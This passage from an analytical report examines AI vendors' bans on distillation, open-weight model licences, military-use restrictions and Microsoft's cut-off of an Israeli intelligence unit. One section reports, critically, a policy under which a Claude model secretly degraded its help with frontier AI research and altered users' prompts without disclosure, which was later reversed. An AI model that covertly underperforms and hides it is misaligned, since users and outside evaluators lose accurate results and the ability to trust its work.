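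The comparison is imperfect, because the judge in the books case objected to the pirated copies but held that the training itself was fair use. In one way, though, that ruling makes the criticism more awkward for Anthropic, which relies on fair use to train on other people's writing while using a contract to stop other developers from training on Claude's output.

### How a vendor tells distillation from heavy use

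Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 per account. A busy programmer could send that many in a month, so a limit on each account would catch ordinary customers and might miss the campaigns. Anthropic said it looks for large volumes of very similar requests, concentrated on a few skills and spread over accounts that act together. Requests to write out the reasoning behind an answer are another sign, because that reasoning is valuable training material.

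An honest customer can produce the same pattern. A bank that asks Claude to classify 500,000 old complaints and explain each decision sends repetitive requests on a narrow subject and collects the reasoning. The text alone doesn't show whether the bank wants to fix its complaints process or train a chatbot. The accounts are more informative, since the bank would normally use one contract in its own name, while a company avoiding a ban may need hundreds of accounts with related payment details or synchronised activity. A customer that distils through a single account in its own name, alongside ordinary work, would be much harder to identify.

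Relay services make distillation even harder to identify. Anthropic said that one network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic linked the campaigns to particular companies using network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from industry partners. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in the result. The evidence is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because the underlying records are not public.

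### A hidden restriction on AI research

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to use Claude itself to restrict the development of rival models. In the 319-page document that accompanied Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give worse help with "frontier" language model development without telling the user. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, citing Wired, reported that the methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of customer organisations.

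Anthropic justified this partly on safety grounds. Its models could now speed up AI research, and it worried that capabilities would improve faster than society could adapt. It kept the measure hidden because hidden safeguards are harder to avoid, and it said this let it target them more narrowly.

Researchers objected strongly. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said that secretly degrading machine learning work was hostile and would also hinder safety research. Will Brown of the AI start-up Prime Intellect pointed out that developers would be unable to tell whether they had triggered the restriction. He also warned that it could affect outside evaluators, who might then publish misleading results from a deliberately degraded model.

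Anthropic apologised within days and said that it would tell users when it refused such a request or sent it to a weaker model. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) also reports the reversal. Anthropic made the blocks broader because visible ones are easier to probe, and it admitted that they would stop more harmless requests. Despite this drawback, researchers who are refused can use another model, and they may otherwise build on an answer that was degraded without notice.

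### Would a court enforce the ban?

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that courts may not enforce many of these terms. They first point out that American copyright protects works by human authors, and a model's answer often has none. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI further weaken their position by assigning any rights they have in the outputs to the customer. A vendor that enforces its ban on training is therefore trying to control text that, under its own contract, belongs to someone else.

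The weights may not have copyright protection either. A training algorithm sets them, and Henderson and Lemley suggest they could count as purely functional, like a procedure. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers license the weights themselves. Distilling Claude doesn't involve copying its weights, so even a strong copyright in them would do little to help Anthropic prevent it.

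Without copyright, the vendor has to rely mainly on contract law, which in the United States is state law. Under a doctrine called preemption, the federal Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright. Congress decided which kinds of work to protect and for how long, and a state may not give someone much the same control over material that Congress left unprotected. A vendor's claim is therefore at risk if a promise not to train on the text amounts to a ban on copying it.

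Courts disagree on when copyright law overrides a contract that restricts copying. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence on a telephone database that copyright did not protect, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who accept it. In 2022 the appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, over the scraping of public posts, reasoning partly that X was in effect creating a private copyright system. The California approach is especially important here because Anthropic and OpenAI both choose California law in their standard contracts for customers outside Europe, although SpaceXSI chooses Texas law.

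Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to do worse in court than rules on responsible use. A ban on harassment restricts what someone does to another person, while a ban on training restricts the reuse of text, which is much closer to what copyright governs. On this reasoning, SpaceXSI's clause looks the most vulnerable because it applies to the output wherever the customer takes it. Anthropic's clause limits what a customer may use the service for, so Anthropic could present it as a condition of access, much like a gym's rule against rival trainers teaching on its premises.

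Bans on competition may also conflict with competition law. California voids many contracts that stop people from carrying on a lawful business. For contracts between companies, however, its courts ask whether a restriction does more harm than good to competition, so a vendor could still defend a narrow ban.

Henderson and Lemley think other federal laws offer only limited help. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects technical locks on copyrighted works, so it is little use if the work has no copyright. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers, so it probably applies better to someone who opens false accounts after a ban than to a paying customer who trains on the model's answers.

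A contract also can't bind people who never agreed to it. If a rival downloads the university's 50,000 published answers and trains on them, the vendor may have a complaint against the university, but it has no contract with the rival.

### What a vendor could recover

Even a vendor that won its case would have to prove its loss. Suppose a start-up spends $300,000 on Claude in a year, trains a chatbot on Claude's answers and earns $20 million from it. Anthropic would need to show how many of the chatbot's customers would otherwise have bought Claude, and how much of the chatbot's quality came from Claude rather than from the start-up's own work.

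Anthropic's standard contract makes this worse by excluding lost profits and capping each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The only exception is the duty to defend the other side against third-party claims. As written, the contract would let Anthropic recover at most $300,000 from the start-up. Anthropic might avoid the cap by proving fraud, because California law does not let a contract limit liability for deliberate wrongs as it can for an ordinary breach.

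OpenAI protected itself better, because its exclusion of lost profits doesn't apply when a customer breaks the restrictions on use, and its cap on liability doesn't apply to wilful misconduct. SpaceXSI also lifts both limits for wilful misconduct. Training a rival model on millions of answers is unlikely to be accidental, so both companies could claim far more than the fees if a court found the clause valid.

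A court order to stop would avoid having to measure the loss, and both Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the right to seek one. But ending a customer's access does not remove what the customer's model has already learned. An order to withdraw the model would do more but would be hard to enforce against a developer in China whose weights are already on thousands of other people's computers.

### Lawsuits, and the effect of unenforceable terms

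Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that model developers had enforced such terms only by suspending accounts, and that none had sought damages or a court order. As of early December 2026, none of the four vendors appears to have sued anyone for breaking a non-compete clause. Microsoft's lawsuit over resold access to its Azure service comes closest, but it concerned stolen credentials and relied on laws against computer intrusion.

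Anthropic publicly accused three named companies of breaking its terms millions of times, yet no lawsuit seems to have followed. The apparent lack of a lawsuit fits Henderson and Lemley's view that vendors doubt their own terms, but it is weak evidence, since a company might also decline to sue in the United States because the defendants and their assets are in China.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that there are good reasons for many of these terms to be unenforceable, because they discourage good-faith research, limit competition and give companies something like copyright in material that copyright law doesn't protect. They accept that developers would then have fewer tools against harmful misuse. They argue that legislators should pass statutes separating good uses from bad ones, so that private companies don't decide this in their terms. That seems right for non-compete clauses in particular,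 because vendors have an obvious interest in making them too broad. However, a statute would be slower to adapt, and someone would still have to decide how learning from a model's answers differs from learning from a book.

A non-compete clause can also affect customers without a lawsuit. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 AI tools, concentrating on copyright, dispute resolution and the provider's right to change the contract. It did not focus on non-compete clauses, but two of its findings are relevant to them. The overwhelming majority of providers can change their terms at any time, so the clause a start-up checks before training a model may change before the training ends. Although 51% of the terms require arbitration, many of those make an exception for intellectual property disputes, so a provider can take such disputes to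 court.

Newman and Sawicki also cite research showing that terms can keep deterring people after the law has made them void. They propose that policymakers consider penalties for companies that overuse one-sided terms, because refusing to enforce the terms still leaves companies a reason to keep them. The same reasoning applies to a ban on competing models. A small start-up may abandon a lawful classifier because its lawyer can't rule out a dispute with OpenAI, while a large developer that expects no lawsuit trains on OpenAI's outputs anyway.

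## Licences for downloadable models and fine-tuning

A vendor that runs its own model can close a customer's account even if no court would enforce its terms. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't cut off access or monitor use. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company can't see the prompts people give to downloaded Llama models or the models' responses. The developer can rely only on the licence to enforce a usage restriction, and the licence may be weak because copyright may not protect the weights.

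People also alter downloaded models and publish the results, so a licence has to define which altered models it still covers and require anyone who shares one to pass on the restrictions.

### Which altered models a licence covers

People make new models from a downloaded one by fine-tuning it, distilling it, or merging its weights with those of one or more other models, usually closely related ones.

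Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which apply to the Gemma models released before Gemma 4, can cover fine-tuned models, merged models and models trained on Gemma's output. Google defines "Model Derivatives" as modifications of Gemma, works based on it, and any model made by transferring patterns from its weights or output "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". A fine-tuned Gemma is a modification, and a merged model carries over patterns from Gemma's weights.

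Whether a model trained on Gemma's answers counts as a derivative depends on the purpose of the training. A small chatbot trained to talk like Gemma is a derivative, but a spam filter trained on 10,000 of Gemma's labels probably isn't. Google could still argue that the filter performs similarly to Gemma on that one task. The licence expressly excludes the answers themselves from its definition of derivatives.

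Google's definition closely follows the one in the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), a family of licences that forbid listed harmful uses of a model. OpenRAIL-M, the version used for the 2022 release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, also covers models trained to imitate another model using its output.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) refers to "derivative works" without defining the term. In copyright law, it means a work based on an earlier one, such as a translation of a novel. A fine-tuned Llama easily fits this definition, and a merged model probably does too, since it still contains Llama's weights in altered form.

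Meta requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's output to put "Llama" at the beginning of the model's name, but accepts that the model may contain no part of Llama itself. Meta's usage policy seems not to cover the new model, because the licence applies the policy to use of the "Llama Materials".

Meta forbids military uses of Llama 4, so an arms maker can't fine-tune the model for its own work. But if a software firm trained a chatbot on Llama's answers to everyday questions, the arms maker could apparently use that chatbot without breaking Meta's policy. If the firm had used an older Gemma model instead, Google's list of prohibited uses would also apply to the arms maker's use of the chatbot.

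| | Llama 4 | Gemma before Gemma 4 | OpenRAIL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned version | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Merged model | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Model trained on outputs | Must have "Llama" in front of its name, but the usage policy seems not to apply | Covered if meant to perform like Gemma | Covered if meant to perform like the original |
| What a distributor must pass on | A copy of the licence | The restrictions as a term of its own contract, and a copy of Google's terms | The restrictions as a term of its own contract, and a copy of the licence |

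A model can also inherit terms from more than one source. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek's distilled models come under both the permissive MIT licence and the licences of the models they started from. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on answers from R1. Meta's rule seems to require a name that starts with "Llama", but Meta doesn't appear to have taken any public action, even though anyone can spot the problem by reading the name.

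### How the restrictions reach the next user

Anyone who distributes an older Gemma model or a derivative must include Google's restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in their agreement with the recipient. They must also notify later users of the restrictions and mark the files they changed. Google counts API access as distribution, so a firm that never hands over the weights must still pass on the restrictions.

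Meta requires less of distributors. They must supply a copy of the Llama licence, display "Built with Llama" and include a short attribution notice. The licence incorporates the usage policy, so supplying the licence also passes on the policy.

A software firm that sells a call centre a transcript sorter built on an older Gemma model must put the usage restrictions in its own contract, so it can hold the call centre to them. If the sorter is built on Llama, the firm can attach Meta's licence instead, which leaves enforcement mostly to Meta. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* links to Meta's licences and use policies and makes customers responsible for complying with them.

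Both arrangements fail if someone passes on a model without the required terms. If a hobbyist fine-tunes Gemma and uploads the result without Google's terms, a company that downloads it may never learn of them. Google's terms are written to bind anyone who uses a derivative, but Chae and colleagues note that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users had no real notice of. If the hobbyist trained a separate model on Gemma's answers, the company may not even know that Gemma was involved. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage problem" and find that developers rarely disclose such influences in a standard way.

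Google can end the licence of anyone who breaks it, and that person must then delete Gemma and all derivatives. Meta's equivalent clause mentions only the Llama Materials, although deleting every portion of Llama would presumably mean deleting most fine-tuned versions too. Google also reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but it has no way to do this on a disconnected computer.

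Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, even unintentionally. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove" safety measures. Deliberately training Llama to stop refusing requests therefore breaks the policy even before anyone uses the resulting model, but doing so by accident doesn't break this clause. Meta can't observe the training in either case.

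### Limits on very large companies and European ones

Meta also uses its licences to exclude particular customers. A company needs Meta's permission to use Llama 4 if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million users in the calendar month before the release, and Meta can refuse at its sole discretion. Meta counts users of websites, software and hardware, so a company can exceed the threshold without offering any AI. The clause dates from Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals.

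The fixed date makes the rule easy to apply but has odd results. Llama 4 came out on April 5, 2025, so only users in March 2025 count. A messaging company that had 650 million users that month and 750 million by June can keep using Llama 4 without asking.

The licence is less clear about a company that was already over the threshold and later buys a small firm that uses Llama. The buyer wasn't the firm's affiliate in March 2025, so on the most natural reading the firm keeps its licence while its new owner has none. The owner may still buy a finished product that contains Llama, because Meta exempts companies that receive the model that way.

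Meta's usage policy for Llama 4 excludes some users based on where they are, whatever they use the models for. It gives individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Both models that Meta released as Llama 4 accept images, so the exclusion covers the whole release. Meta first announced in July 2024 that it would withhold such models from the EU, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment.

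Anthropic excludes companies according to who owns them, but Meta considers only where the licensee is based. On Meta's reading, a Munich carmaker's Boston subsidiary may develop products with Llama 4 as long as the parent takes no part in the work. A company based in Boston may also have engineers in its Munich office develop products with the model. Those engineers may not use it for private projects, but like anyone else in the EU, they may use a product that contains it.

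The exclusion therefore does little to keep Llama 4 away from Europeans. It mainly affects European developers, who can't build on the model but may have to compete in their own market with American companies that can.

### Military use of Llama

In its Llama 4 policy, Meta forbids activities that risk death or bodily harm, and lists "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" among its examples. The wording includes any use "related to" those fields, so Meta seems to treat all military use as dangerous, even a task that could hurt nobody, such as translating a canteen menu.

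Meta has explained more precisely what it means by another item on the same list, the operation of critical infrastructure. An electricity company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, but a certified infrastructure operator may use it for unrelated work. Meta offers no similar explanation of "military".

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model. According to their paper, published that June, they fine-tuned the model to answer military questions and wanted it to process intelligence and support operational decisions. The paper did not specify whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

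Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It also argued that a single outdated American model hardly mattered given how much China was investing in AI. A Meta executive questioned what the researchers could have achieved with only about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

The use Reuters described is plainly military, and a fine-tuned Llama is a derivative under almost any definition. But Meta had no practical way to stop it, because a demand to delete the model would have depended on the Chinese army's cooperation. The breach became public because the researchers wrote about it, and a more secretive group could have done the same work unnoticed. Meta's doubts about the tool's value were reasonable, though even a small set of examples can adapt a model to a specialised field.

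Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. One contractor, Scale AI, was fine-tuning Llama for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta extended the exception to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and EU institutions.

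The same kind of work therefore breaches Meta's licence in Beijing but is approved in San Francisco. The written policy restricts a use, but in practice Meta's exceptions make the restriction depend on who the customer is. The Llama 4 policy, dated April 2025, doesn't mention these exceptions. Meta invites government agencies and their partners to ask about uses that the licence prohibits, and decides case by case.

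Meta's ban on military use probably influences defence contractors and armies that care about complying with a licence, many of which are in allied countries and can get an exception. The Chinese army has no prospect of an exception, and Meta can't make it comply.

### Google and Meta loosen their licences

In April 2026, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows people to use, change and redistribute a work for any purpose if they keep certain notices. Google wrote in *Gemma 4* (2026) that developers could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". In its launch post, the company presented the change as a response to feedback from users who wanted fewer barriers.

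Meta followed in August with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called its Apache licence a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old". According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a single data-centre graphics card with 80 GB of memory is enough for a light version of fine-tuning. An arms maker barred from fine-tuning Llama 4 by its licence can fine-tune Muse Glimmer or Gemma 4 without breaching theirs.

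Meta's model card *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* mentions a usage policy, but the link to it appears to be an unfilled placeholder. The policy might not bind anyone even if the link worked. Chae and colleagues explain that Apache 2.0 grants broad, unconditional rights, doesn't require users to accept it, and sets out all the conditions for redistribution. In their view, this leaves no room for a separate list of forbidden uses. Alibaba has the same problem with Qwen, which it mostly publishes under Apache 2.0 but for which it also has a usage policy that the model cards don't mention.

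In October, Meta went back to a custom licence for Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, so others presumably have to pay or ask permission. Meta dropped its custom terms only for the smaller, less valuable model, which suggests that its reasons are at least partly commercial.

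The older licences remain in force. Google's April revision of the Gemma terms leaves out Gemma 4 but still covers earlier models. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that Meta's August change to the Llama 3 licence only updated web addresses. Users who find the old restrictions inconvenient can switch to a newer model, but they may have to repeat their fine-tuning.

### How many models carry restrictions

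*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examines 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Only about 650,000 had a licence. Of those, 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence and 12.1% had one that restricts use (the researchers count the Llama and Gemma licences in this group). So fewer than 80,000 repositories, under 5% of the total, stated such restrictions. Some of the roughly one million without a licence are probably derivatives of Llama or Gemma whose makers left the terms out.

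McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing, and the number of restricted models may well have grown. But an earlier study they cite found that the share of models with restrictions had passed 20% within 18 months of mid-2022, so the share has since fallen unless the two studies counted differently.

The team also ran a website that generates custom licences. Users chose whether to license a model, source code or an application, and could add up to 15 optional restrictions to the ten mandatory ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025 they created 308 licences, not counting obvious tests, and about half of them customised the restrictions. Creating a licence doesn't mean releasing a model under it, so these figures are better evidence of the restrictions people wanted than of those they applied.

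Clauses on deception, lawbreaking and malware were the most common. McDuff and colleagues suggest that clauses on warfare and on injury or death may be less common because people find it hard to imagine a text model causing such harm. ChatBIT, however, is a text model intended for military use.

McDuff and colleagues argue that developers urgently need tools to check whether users obey these licences. Existing scanners can detect licensed code in a program but are less able to show what the program is for. They suggest public channels for reporting violations, fingerprints that identify a model's origin and watermarks that identify its output. A fingerprint could help Meta prove that a tool like ChatBIT was built on Llama, if Meta could get access to it. It wouldn't reveal what an army was doing with the model on a closed network. University labs and other small developers may also lack the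 staff to follow up on reports.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 425 stated a licence, but only 106 (21.2%) came with a usage policy. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation. The count predates Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, so the share with a binding policy may have fallen since.

One proposal is for a version of the Apache licence with a usage policy attached, and for "safety cards" that disclose which other models influenced a model's training. The new licence would remove the conflict between Apache 2.0 and usage policies. However, it would not count as open source, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, doesn't allow licences to exclude fields of use. Google and Meta seem unlikely to adopt the licence, since they have just moved in the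 opposite direction, partly to please developers.

Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits will often be impractical. They suggest showing consent screens before downloads and removing repeatedly misused models from hosting sites. A consent screen would at least give users notice of the terms. Removing a model would stop new downloads from that site, but people could still use the copies they already have.

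### Fine-tuning on the vendor's servers

Vendors of closed models can also offer fine-tuning without releasing the weights. The customer uploads a file of example requests and answers, the vendor trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the API. The vendor can therefore inspect the examples, test the fine-tuned model and close the account.

When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it screened customers' training data with its moderation service and a system based on GPT-4. By 2025, OpenAI also tested the finished model in 13 safety categories and blocked the model if too many answers in a category failed. Microsoft introduced similar checks for customers who fine-tuned OpenAI's models on Azure, screening the data for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content before training and testing the model's answers afterwards.

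These checks can find harmful content, but they reveal little about the customer's purpose. If a defence contractor uploads 5,000 ordinary questions and answers about truck maintenance, neither check is likely to stop the training. OpenAI now requires approval for national security uses, but it would have to learn from the contractor or other evidence that the trucks belong to an army. OpenAI can still monitor requests to the fine-tuned model, which Meta can't do with a downloaded Llama.

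Contracts make the customer responsible for most consequences of using or fine-tuning a model. In its older business terms, for example, OpenAI promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but not those arising from a customer's own fine-tuning. Meta offers Llama users no such protection and requires them to cover third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. Google makes users of its older Gemma models solely responsible for the output.

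Under the EU's AI Act, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool can become the tool's provider, whether or not it fine-tunes the model. The original developer's options for dealing with misuse depend on where the model runs. OpenAI can switch off a model that the employer fine-tuned on OpenAI's servers and then misused. If the employer downloaded and fine-tuned Llama instead, Meta can end the licence but has to rely on the employer or a court to get the model deleted.

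## Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli military unit

A vendor can switch off a service it runs on its own computers, but it first has to find out how the customer is using it. On September 25, 2025, Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Journalists had reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft did not open any of the unit's files, so it had to judge the unit's purpose from other evidence.

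### Two press reports and two reviews

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), published by the Associated Press (AP) in February 2025, cites internal company figures showing that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models rose to nearly 200 times its earlier level after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. By July 2024 the military was storing more than 13.6 petabytes of data on Microsoft's servers. An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. He said he could then search the text, for example for people giving each other directions, and compare the results with the military's own targeting systems.

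OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft. Microsoft did not comment until May, when it announced the results of an internal review and "additional fact-finding" by an outside firm (Microsoft, 2025). The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms. It also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in other companies' clouds.

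Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) pointed out in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or release the firm's report. Microsoft also wouldn't say whether the reviewers had spoken to the Israeli military.

On August 6, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call published a much more specific allegation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, moved recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank to a separate area of Azure. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects, but on Azure it aimed to store "a million calls an hour". Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in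 Gaza. Several also said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft replied that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold Israel's defense ministry cloud services, including translation.

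Microsoft's first review concentrated on whether its technology had harmed people in the war. An investigator looking for a link to a particular airstrike could overlook an archive of phone calls, but Microsoft had also cleared the ministry of breaking its terms. On August 15, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review whether the unit was storing calls obtained through mass surveillance. Six weeks into this second review, Microsoft withdrew services from the unit.

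### What Microsoft switched off

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled "specified IMOD subscriptions and their services", referring to Israel's Ministry of Defense. These included particular cloud storage and AI services, but Smith did not list them, say how many subscriptions were disabled or name the military unit. News organisations identified it as Unit 8200.

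Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued, and so did most of its other business with the ministry. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an AP report, said the military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says the company still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation.

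An Azure subscription is an account through which a customer buys services, receives bills and controls who can use the services, and a large customer can have many. Microsoft hasn't explained why it acted against particular subscriptions, but its contract and its evidence both support limiting the action in that way. Under its terms for online services, Microsoft may suspend a customer that breaks the Acceptable Use Policy "only to the extent reasonably necessary". Cutting off the whole ministry would have stopped work that nobody had accused of breaking the rules, including defence against cyberattacks.

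Microsoft couldn't solve the problem by withdrawing a product either. It could restrict police face recognition by requiring approval for the Identify command, but there is no separate command for storing intercepted calls, and Unit 8200 used the same storage as a bank or a hospital. Subscriptions were the smallest unit Microsoft could both switch off and link, from its own records, to a particular part of the military. It therefore enforced a restriction on use with a tool that could only target accounts.

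### Judging a purpose from invoices and emails

Microsoft says that neither it nor Covington read the ministry's files. They used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith reported that these supported "elements" of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

Neither example breaks a rule by itself, since a military payroll office might store files in the Netherlands and translate documents. Smith said the purpose of the cut-off was to ensure that the services "are not used for mass surveillance of civilians", which is more careful than the many news reports that said Microsoft had confirmed mass surveillance.

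The amount of data stored is more suggestive. Leaked documents described by +972 Magazine put Israeli military data in the Netherlands at 11,500 terabytes, which the magazine equates to roughly 200 million hours of audio. If all of that were calls by 50,000 suspects, each suspect would have 4,000 hours of recordings. That is hard to believe, so an audio archive that size would suggest the unit was recording far more people. But the figure covers the whole military, and nobody outside knows how much of it was audio or belonged to Unit 8200. Drone video would fill the same space much faster, and an invoice shows only the number of terabytes, not their contents.

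A vendor can learn more about a customer's purpose from correspondence, because customers sometimes explain what they want. Microsoft's engineers worked with the unit daily, according to one leaked document. The unit told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret material, and that it was running out of space for audio files. An intelligence source said the unit's staff were not supposed to tell Microsoft exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". However, a customer can hide its purpose by leaving it out of its emails. The documents on the 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander did not mention Palestinians.

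Microsoft therefore also relied on the journalists. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, but Microsoft's final summary mentions no such evidence. Asking the customer is a sensible way to deal with files the vendor won't read, since the customer can explain what is in them. It works less well with an intelligence agency, which may be unable to explain honestly without revealing secrets.

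The evidence was probably strong enough to suspend the AI services. Microsoft's current terms let it limit access to them if it has "a reasonable basis to believe" that a customer is breaking its rules. The same evidence would be weaker support for a claim about how the unit used any particular recording. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) similarly notes that nobody at Microsoft examined what the military had stored, so questions about its operational use remain unanswered.

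### Where the ban on mass surveillance appears

Smith wrote that "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians", and that the company had applied this principle everywhere for more than two decades. Microsoft also says its standard terms prohibit such use, though the terms themselves are less direct.

The Acceptable Use Policy applies to every online service, including storage. A July 2026 copy forbids customers to break the law or "violate the rights of others", but it doesn't mention surveillance. The version of Microsoft's AI code of conduct in force during the dispute prohibited unlawful surveillance of a person, and also any "ongoing surveillance" using people's personal data without their valid consent. But this code covers only AI services, so it doesn't apply to plain storage.

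| Service | An ordinary use | The reported use | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A phone company keeps calls to its helpline | Keeping millions of intercepted calls | Acceptable Use Policy |
| Transcription | A court produces a record of its hearings | Turning intercepted calls into searchable text | Acceptable Use Policy and AI code |
| Translation | An army translates a repair manual | Translating what Palestinians say on the phone | Acceptable Use Policy and AI code |

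For storage, Microsoft has to argue that keeping the recordings breaks a law or violates the callers' rights. That is reasonable, since privacy is a widely recognised human right, but the policy doesn't specify whose law counts. The army says it complies with international law, while a Dutch regulator might apply European data protection law to the same files. Microsoft would not have needed this argument if the policy had explicitly banned mass surveillance, but the July 2026 copy still had no such ban, ten months after the cut-off.

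The AI code, by contrast, forbids more than Microsoft's principle does. Suppose the unit records 200 militia commanders and uses Azure to transcribe their calls. The code prohibits the transcription because the commanders are under ongoing surveillance and have not consented to it. Microsoft's principle doesn't cover this case, since it is not mass surveillance and the commanders are arguably not civilians. The code's clause makes no exception for warrants or armies. Microsoft presumably doesn't enforce it literally, since police who used Azure to transcribe a court-ordered wiretap would also break it.

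Suppose instead that the unit records everyone but keeps the recordings on its own servers, and sends Azure only the 500 calls a day that its software flags. Microsoft would see a modest translation job and have almost no chance of noticing the mass surveillance behind it. Whether Microsoft was helping with that surveillance would depend on how broadly one reads "facilitate". The broader reading seems better, because the unit could find those 500 calls only by recording all the others.

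Microsoft's principle protects civilians of every nationality, whereas the exclusion in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon covered only Americans. The principle also has no exception for surveillance with a good purpose. The intelligence officers' claim that the archive prevented attacks may be true, but it doesn't change how the unit collected the calls. In the weeks after October 7, Microsoft did help the Israeli government look for hostages, outside its normal commercial terms. Microsoft says it reviewed those requests and refused some.

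### Could the unit simply move its data?

Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft employee and an organiser of the protest group No Azure for Apartheid, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but complained that it affected only a few services for one unit. Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups urged Microsoft to suspend all business that contributes to abuses by Israeli government bodies.

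The AP asked Microsoft how it would stop the military from moving the work to another of the military's subscriptions, and Microsoft wouldn't say. The terms bind every subscription, so a move would be another breach, but Microsoft would have to detect it. Microsoft could probably notice if thousands of terabytes appeared in another military account, but it would have much more trouble noticing a translation job spread over 50 accounts that already translate other things.

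The unit could also use another company's cloud, and it seems to have prepared to do so before Microsoft acted. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* states that the unit hurriedly moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands after the August article, possibly to AWS. Neither the army nor Amazon responded to requests for comment. Microsoft's summary cites public reporting that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor.

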